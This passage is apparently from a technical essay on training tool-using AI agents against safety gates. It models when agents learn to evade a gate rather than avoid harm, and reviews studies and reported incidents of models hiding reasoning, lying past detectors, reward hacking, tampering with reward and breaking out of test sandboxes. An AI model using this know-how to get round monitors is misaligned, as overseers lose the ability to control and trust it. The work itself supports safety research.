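Because of the factor $P$, tasks with many blocks get the least weight. If the gate blocks 90% of a task's rollouts, a group of 16 keeps 1.6 on average, and a rollout left alone in its group has an advantage of zero.

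A trainer can restore some pressure by leaving blocked rollouts out of the loss but keeping their rewards in the baseline. Zhou and colleagues show that the update, averaged over the rollouts that remain, is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P$$

The new term favours avoiding blocks if unblocked rollouts do better than average. Suppose B had failed, as C did. With all four rewards in the baseline, A's advantage is +1.73 and D's is −0.58, so on balance the update reinforces what these two unblocked rollouts have in common. If B and C had both passed, A's advantage would be +0.58 and D's −1.73, and the update would discourage what they have in common. Truncated rollouts usually do worse than finished ones, so the term correctly favours avoiding truncation. Agents often recover from a blocked call, so for safety blocks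 the term may be close to zero or even work against avoiding them.

### What happened when trainers filtered rollouts

People who train language models already discard rollouts that contain malformed or truncated output. These rollouts are not discarded for containing calls that a safety gate refused, but the results of discarding them still show what can happen to a behaviour once it no longer contributes to the loss.

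Filtering helped most in the experiments by Xue and colleagues. They define a void turn as one that contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, for example because the model stopped in the middle of a line. Tool output often looks unlike the text a model was trained on, and after reading it the model tends to write increasingly improbable tokens. These tokens often lead to void turns, and they cause huge gradients that can ruin training. Xue and colleagues mask every rollout that contains a void turn. They also tested a version that stopped the rollout at the void turn but kept it in the loss. The table gives the best scores of Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems.

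| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-turn RL | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Stop at a void turn, keep the rollout in the loss | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Filter out rollouts with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |

Xue and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two rows to credit assignment. A rollout that stops at a void turn almost always fails, so the update also discourages the sound reasoning before it. Ending the episode at a blocked action has the same effect. But void turns are rare in successful rollouts and usually mean the model's output has broken down, whereas a forbidden install can be a fluent, deliberate command in a rollout that succeeds. Xue and colleagues warn that void turns may not be a useful signal in other kinds of task.

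*DAPO* masks truncated answers because a penalty would also punish sound reasoning that was merely long. Adding this masking to plain GRPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36. *DAPO* later added a penalty that grows as an answer nears the length limit, and the score rose from 38 to 41, so some pressure against long answers was still useful.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extended the filter to coding agents. It masks rollouts that fill the context window, run out of steps or take more than 20 minutes to generate. In a test with Qwen3-14B, masking them prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Together AI's explanation is that an agent can fix the bug by luck, fail to notice, and then edit random files until its steps run out. If the tests still pass, the update reinforces the random edits. Rollout B's success would similarly reinforce the forbidden install.

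Other researchers found that the behaviour they filtered out became more common. *UloRL* (2025) reports that output length grew rapidly when truncated answers were masked, and it scores them as wrong instead. In *VL Norm* (2025), masking truncated answers led to the longest responses of all the methods compared, probably because the longest answers were no longer penalised.

The clearest case comes from Zhou and colleagues, who trained Qwen3.5-9B with PPO on 200 coding problems. When they left truncated rollouts out of both policy and critic updates, the average reward of finished rollouts rose, but the share of truncated rollouts approached 100% and the average reward over all rollouts stayed low. Truncation also increased in a repeat of the test on mathematics problems. Keeping truncated rollouts in the critic's training worked better, as the extra term in the formula would suggest, but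 the mathematics run still collapsed later, and they needed further changes to the critic to make training stable.

When *SWE-Master* tried *DeepSWE*'s filter, reward fell steadily and then collapsed. The paper attributes this to its agent's extensive earlier supervised training on long tasks and to its harder problems. Early in RL, about 20% of rollouts hit a limit, and 24.3% of the truncated rollouts had solved the task. *SWE-Master* now submits whatever code exists when time runs out and gives half the usual reward if it passes.

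*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) may explain part of this disagreement. Filtering truncated answers helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens, but training without the filter did better at 32,000. A tight limit cuts off many good answers, so penalizing them mostly adds noise, while an answer that exceeds a generous limit is more likely to be a real failure. By the same reasoning, filtering makes more sense for a gate whose blocks are mostly mistakes than for one that is usually right.

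Two successors handle failures differently depending on their type. One of them, *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), trains research agents and leaves truncated rollouts out of the loss but keeps them in the group's baseline. With small models such as Qwen3-4B, malformed tool calls became more frequent after about 40 training steps and eventually crashed the run, so the trainer now ends the rollout when one occurs and treats it as a format violation.

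*Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discards rollouts in which a tool call failed and the final answer was wrong. This rule would be dangerous if applied to safety blocks. In the four-rollout example, it would discard C, leaving A, B and D with advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. The only forbidden install left in the batch would be in B, which succeeded, so the update would make that install more likely.

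### When dropping a block is reasonable

The best argument for dropping blocked actions is that gates sometimes block harmless calls, and dropping the blocks at least doesn't teach the agent to avoid those calls. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues for masking rollouts that exceed its limits, because penalizing them would discourage the agent from exploring at length.

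Dropping also adds no incentive to disguise calls from the gate, whereas a penalty encourages the agent to do anything that prevents a block. But if a disguised call gets through and the task succeeds, the rollout stays in the batch, and the update reinforces it like any other success.

The argument against dropping blocked actions is that the agent's tendency to make forbidden calls goes uncorrected. If the agent attempts a forbidden call in 10% of its rollouts before training, nothing in the loss directly lowers that rate, and updates for other reasons may raise it. The deployed gate then has to catch every attempt. If the rate stays at 10% and the gate misses one attempt in ten, a forbidden call will run in about 1% of tasks.

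*SWE-Master* masks rollouts in which a container failed to start or a server returned an error, since the agent didn't cause these failures, but it keeps blocked git commands in the loss. A trainer could reasonably make a similar distinction and drop only the blocks that a reviewer has overturned or that a gate outage caused.

### Logging what the loss leaves out

A dropped action can disappear from the records as well as from the training update. *ClawGym II* (2026) trains agents that run inside existing software such as OpenClaw, which prompts the model again after a malformed tool call. The trainer arranges all the responses in a tree, keeps the branch with the longest valid continuation and discards the shorter ones ("dead leaves"). If a gate prompted the model again after every forbidden call, the same procedure would delete those calls from the training data. The transcripts would then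 contain no record of the agent triggering the gate, even if it had done so often.

Developers may keep the data they exclude from training without recording why they excluded it. In NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*, each training example has a loss multiplier that the developer can set to 0 to mask the example. The zero doesn't show whether a server crashed or the agent tried to delete a database. The format allows extra fields, so a developer can store the reason with the multiplier.

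For every blocked action that the loss leaves out, a useful log would contain:

- the exact call, the task and the transcript up to that point
- the rule that the call broke and the version of the gate
- what the agent read afterwards
- whether the trainer masked the turn, discarded the rollout or asked for a new response
- the reward the rollout earned, or would have earned.

Developers should compute the block rate over all sampled rollouts before any filtering, and plot the average reward with and without the discarded rollouts. In the run by Zhou and colleagues where nearly every rollout ended up truncated, a chart of only the finished rollouts would have shown steady progress.

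Single training steps are too noisy to reveal a trend. With 512 rollouts per step and a block rate of 2%, the gate blocks about 10 rollouts per step, and chance alone moves that number between about 4 and 17. Over 20 steps the expected total is about 205, give or take 28, so a rise to 3%, or about 307, would stand out. (Rollouts of the same task tend to resemble each other, so the real variation is somewhat larger.)

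A developer can also use the saved transcripts to test whether the model is becoming more likely to propose blocked calls, even if the training tasks have since changed. The developer restarts the current model from the point just before each blocked call, samples several continuations with the gate on, and counts those in which the model proposes the call again.

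## Does the agent learn to avoid the harm or to get round the gate?

The block rate can fall because the agent has stopped attempting the forbidden act or because it now does the same thing in a form the gate doesn't detect, and the gate's logs look the same in both cases.

### What a missed act is worth

Suppose a forbidden act earns the agent $g$ more than following the rule would, provided it gets past the gate. The gate catches the act with probability $d$, and each catch costs the agent $p$. Compared with following the rule, the expected payoff is

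$$(1-d)\,g - d\,p$$

An agent can often reach the same result in several ways, and a gate usually detects some of them better than others. The table shows the payoff of three forms of the same act when $g = 0.3$.

| How often the gate catches this form | $p=0$ | $p=1$ | $p=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.03 | −0.87 | −2.67 |
| 10% of the time | 0.27 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| Never | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

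Even without a penalty, blocking favours the form of the action that the gate usually misses, because the other form rarely runs. With a penalty of 1, the often-caught form is no longer worth taking but the rarely caught form still is, and the gap in expected reward between them grows from 0.24 to 1.04. The gap is $(d_1 - d_2)(g + p)$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the higher and lower catch rates, $g$ is the reward when the action runs and $p$ is the penalty, so raising the penalty always widens it.

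A form is worth trying whenever $d < g/(g+p)$. That threshold is 23% for a penalty of 1 and 9% for a penalty of 3, so a larger penalty leaves fewer forms worth trying. But it has no effect on a form the gate never catches, and the Road Runner agent found roughly that kind of gap in its Blocker. Large penalties can also teach an agent to give up, as the four-rollout example showed.

Group-relative training affects how fast this happens. Suppose 40% of rollouts contain the often-caught form, 1% contain the rarely caught form and the rest follow the rule. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the rarely caught form has an average advantage of +0.26 with no penalty and +0.52 with a penalty of 1, because the penalties lower the mean reward. With the penalty, rollouts that follow the rule also have a positive advantage, +0.35, and they are far more common, so training may at first move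 mostly towards compliance. Once the often-caught form has died out, following the rule earns 0 and the rarely caught form earns 0.17 on average, so the agent will drift towards the rarely caught form if it still samples it.

### When the penalty still helps

The model doesn't imply that penalties always teach evasion. If an agent can delete records only through one database function whose arguments the gate can read, there may be no way to delete them that the gate misses. An agent with a shell has many more ways to try.

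The agent also has to try the uncaught form before training can reinforce it. In a run of 200 steps with 512 rollouts each, a form that the model would use once in 100,000 rollouts appears about once on average and has a 36% chance of never appearing. But a language model trained on text about system administration may try another route as soon as it receives a refusal, so its exploration can be much better directed than an Atari agent's.

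The best hope is that the penalties generalize. In the example above, the agent uses the often-caught form 40 times as often as the other, so if the two forms share much of their reasoning, penalties on the first may also suppress the second. This has to happen early, because once the agent abandons the often-caught form, it no longer incurs the penalties that could generalize.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* considers a similar problem for schemers, meaning models that secretly pursue goals of their own. In its simplest model, training removes every schemer the monitor can catch and does nothing else. If the chances before training are 60% aligned, 30% catchable schemer and 10% uncatchable schemer (invented numbers), they become about 86% aligned and 14% uncatchable schemer, so both the best and the worst outcomes are more likely. On these assumptions, the post concludes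 that developers should almost never train against such monitors, but it then adds a term for generalization, which can change the answer.

This trade-off is often more favourable with blocked tool calls than with schemers. A forbidden install that goes undetected usually does limited harm, and developers can look for it afterwards in the files it leaves behind. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues for being more open to training on imperfect measures of good behaviour, but grants that such training also partly selects for misbehaviour that the measure doesn't detect.

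### What happened when researchers trained against detectors

In the best-known experiment, described in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), a second model monitored the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The trainer subtracted reward when that reasoning showed a plan to cheat on the task. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that the reasoning in this experiment changed to avoid triggering the monitor. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cheating persisted.

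Skaf and colleagues extended the finding with a simpler monitor that penalized listed words. Small models learned to use unlisted substitutes and kept solving the tasks in the same way. In one task, they also replaced words that training had never penalized.

Cundy and Gleave's experiment comes closest to the payoff model, because they varied the catch rate. They built about 65,000 examples in which an assistant is asked about something in its instructions and can tell the truth or lie. A detector reads the model's internal activations and flags likely lies. An uncaught lie is worth 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1. These values determine which answer a simulated labeller prefers, and a reward model learns from the labels.

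An uncaught lie scores 1 more than the truth and a caught lie scores 2 less, so lying should raise the expected reward only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. But Llama-3.1-8B trained with GRPO became deceptive in more than 85% of its answers once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies.

Part of the reason is that the catch rate applied to the lies in the dataset, while during training the model wrote new ones and GRPO reinforced those that scored well. A gate's measured catch rate has the same weakness. A gate that stops 90% of the agent's forbidden calls in a test before training may not stop 90% of the ones it makes later.

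| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the dataset | Lies in the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the model never tries its own lies during training and learns which ones earn reward. The deception rate of models trained this way stayed below 25% when lies were caught at realistic rates. People who train tool-using agents mostly use methods that let the model explore, so this result gives them little reassurance.

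The strength of the pull towards the reference model also mattered. At a catch rate of about 70%, a strong pull towards an honest reference kept the GRPO model mostly honest, while a weak pull led to about 90% undetected lies. At a catch rate of about 90%, the strength made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave note that recent training of reasoning models uses increasingly weak pulls, so this protection may not be available at larger scales.

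The experiment also tested a reward model that reproduced the true rewards more accurately, and this generally led to more deception. A penalty for each blocked call is even more exact, because the gate's verdict enters the reward without a learned approximation. The experiment is limited evidence about gates, though, because it used one dataset, no tools, and models that had already been trained to be honest.

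Later work partly supports this worry and partly eases it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models learned from rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour, and the monitor's biggest failures were cheats it missed. A stronger monitor caught more of them in coding and in a task about length, but not in a task with a biased language model judge, where the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) finds that models struggle to reason in a code that looks like innocent text, and reports that nobody has yet seen a production model do so. One possible explanation it gives is that current training puts little direct pressure on the reasoning, which would no longer hold if developers began to apply that pressure.

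### How a gate differs from a monitor of reasoning

These experiments mostly concern what a model writes, whereas a gate blocks actions. A model can satisfy a reasoning monitor by changing only its words and still carry out the cheat. To get past a gate, it has to find a different call that still has the forbidden effect. This leaves it fewer options, so evading a gate should be harder to learn than evading a reasoning monitor.

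A model can also evade a monitor by writing no reasoning for it to check. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), the trainer gives +1 when the monitor sees no cheating in the reasoning, −1 when it sees some, and 0.5 when there is no reasoning to check. If the monitor catches a cheating model that reasons openly with probability $d$, the model earns $1-2d$ from the monitor on average. When $d$ is above a quarter, the model would earn more by writing no reasoning, leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting. An agent can't get round a gate in the same way, because a tool call it doesn't make has no effect.

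If the gate checks only the call, an agent that plans a forbidden install openly gets blocked as often as one that plans it silently. The penalty gives the agent no direct reason to hide its plans, although it may still discourage the phrases that tend to come before blocked calls. If the gate also checks the reasoning, two agents that submit the same call can get different verdicts, and the one with the more reassuring explanation gets more reward.

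A gate that checks each call separately can miss a series of acceptable steps that add up to something nobody would have approved. A monitor that reads the whole transcript is more likely to catch this. Anthropic tested both kinds of detector on transcripts of incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that relied on the chain of thought missed one of the incidents because they accepted the model's repeated claim that its surroundings were simulated.

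### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work unattended for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it found a way past a scanner that had blocked it, and both its reasoning and its comments to the user described this as its aim. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. In replays of a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The post doesn't trace the behaviour to any particular reward.

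In July, models in a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls that isolated them and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attempts to probe the environment beyond the limits of the task had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, also from August, gives examples of tasks in which the agent reached its goal by unintended means and received a positive reward, which can reinforce such behaviour. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the July incident.

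In the payoff model, these examples belong in the column with no penalty and the row where nothing catches the act. The agents received the full reward for success, however they achieved it. The examples show that ordinary outcome rewards can encourage agents to go past restrictions, but they don't test whether penalizing blocked actions would have reduced or increased this behavior.

The same evaluation also shows how $g$ depends on the task. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A forbidden route can add at most half the reward when a permitted route works half the time, but it can add all of the reward when no permitted route works.

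Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), also from August, reports that the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating could earn reward, to test what such flawed environments teach. In simulations, the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models behaved as badly. Rewarding one undetected shortcut can evidently teach a broader willingness to break rules, much as developers hope that penalties will teach a model to avoid harm more broadly.

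Anthropic's real incidents are less consistent with the idea that agents learn to get round the gate. A configuration mistake had given the models internet access, so they didn't need to get past a barrier to go online. In its later assessment, Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness but no attempts to evade oversight, and it could not identify a single root cause in training.

### Separating the gate from the training signal

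Much of the trouble comes from using the same gate to block calls and set the penalty, because any form of the harm it misses is neither blocked nor penalized. A developer can instead use the gate only to block calls and have a separate reviewer set the penalty from a random sample of full transcripts, including those with no blocked calls.

Suppose the reviewer reads 20% of transcripts and recognizes 80% of forbidden acts in them, whatever form they take. An attempt then has a 16% chance of a penalty whether or not the gate stopped it, and its payoff is

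$$(1-d)\,g - 0.16\,p$$

With a penalty of 2 and $g=0.3$, the often-caught form is worth −0.29 and the rarely caught form −0.05, so the agent gains from neither. The gap between them stays at 0.24 however large the penalty is, because the penalty no longer depends on what the gate can detect. A real reviewer will spot some forms more easily than others, so some of the extra gap will return. But the reviewer has more time than a gate and can look at the whole task and its results, which should make its accuracy more even across forms.

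For its evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape the test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the version for RL environments is "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring", but doesn't describe the modification. Anthropic may have removed the classifier's verdict from the reward, but ending a rollout also changes the agent's reward (see the section on termination).

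Software errors can let a signal into training that the design was meant to keep out. Anthropic found that configuration errors had caused some of its runs to train on the model's chain of thought, which the company works hard to avoid. A developer who wants to keep a gate's verdicts out of the reward should test for it, for example by flipping the verdicts in a batch of stored rollouts and checking that no advantage changes.

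### Detectors that never touch the reward

The reviewer's verdicts still go into training, so in time the agent may learn what the reviewer misses. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend adding a held-out monitor whose verdicts never go into training.

A held-out detector can help show whether the agent has learned to avoid the harm or to get round the gate. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 1,000 rollouts contain a forbidden act before training, and the gate blocks 90 of them. After training, it blocks 9. If the gate still catches 90% of attempts, the agent now makes 10 attempts and one gets through. If the agent has moved to a form that the gate catches 10% of the time, it makes 90 attempts and 81 get through, compared with 10 before training. The number of blocked acts falls by 90% in both cases, but a held-out detector that checks 200 of the unblocked rollouts would find about 16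 forbidden acts in the second case and most likely none in the first. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) states the general warning in its title.

The detector used in training can sometimes help with this check. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the deceptive model's answers scored just low enough to avoid a flag, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those answers but would also have raised more false alarms. If a gate produces a risk score, developers could check whether calls have begun to cluster just below the blocking threshold.

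Keeping a detector out of the reward doesn't make it independent. If it is the same language model as the gate with a different prompt, a call that gets past one will probably get past the other. Developers can also make the detector less reliable by repeatedly changing the rewards and rerunning training until it flags nothing. This selects for models that it doesn't flag, though far more slowly than training directly against the detector would.

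When a detector raises an alarm, the first step is to find the cause. In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in a training run, went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the environments before continuing. It did not penalise the model for what the detectors found, so training did not teach the model what they looked for. Among other problems, the model had learned to pile up disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty, a small example of what can happen when a measure of good behaviour becomes a target.

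### A way to stop, and repairs to the gate

Credit for reporting an obstacle, discussed in the section on error messages, also lowers the catch rate that the gate needs. On a task with no permitted solution, suppose that getting past the gate earns 1, a catch earns $-p$ and a report earns $r$. The forbidden act is then worth trying only if

$$d < \frac{1-r}{1+p}$$

With a penalty of 1, giving a report a reward of 0.5 lowers the catch rate needed to remove the incentive from 50% to 25%. A form of the action that the gate catches only 10% of the time is still worth 0.8 on average, so a report would have to earn more than 0.8 to be the better option.

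OpenAI now plans to use more graders that reward models for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to confirm beforehand that a task can be solved, which addresses the same pressure by screening out broken tasks.

When someone finds a forbidden act that got through, repairing the gate lowers the act's payoff. In the first example, raising the catch rate from 10% to 90% lowers it from 0.17 to −0.87. But the agent has already learned the act, so the developer may need to go back to an earlier version of the model or keep training until the behaviour fades. The agent may also switch to another form of the act, as happened each time Skaf and colleagues lengthened one of their lists of penalized words. A rule about a command's effects, like the earlier check on package sources, leaves fewer alternative forms than a rule about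 the command's text.

Repairs also depend on people believing warnings about flawed environments. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.
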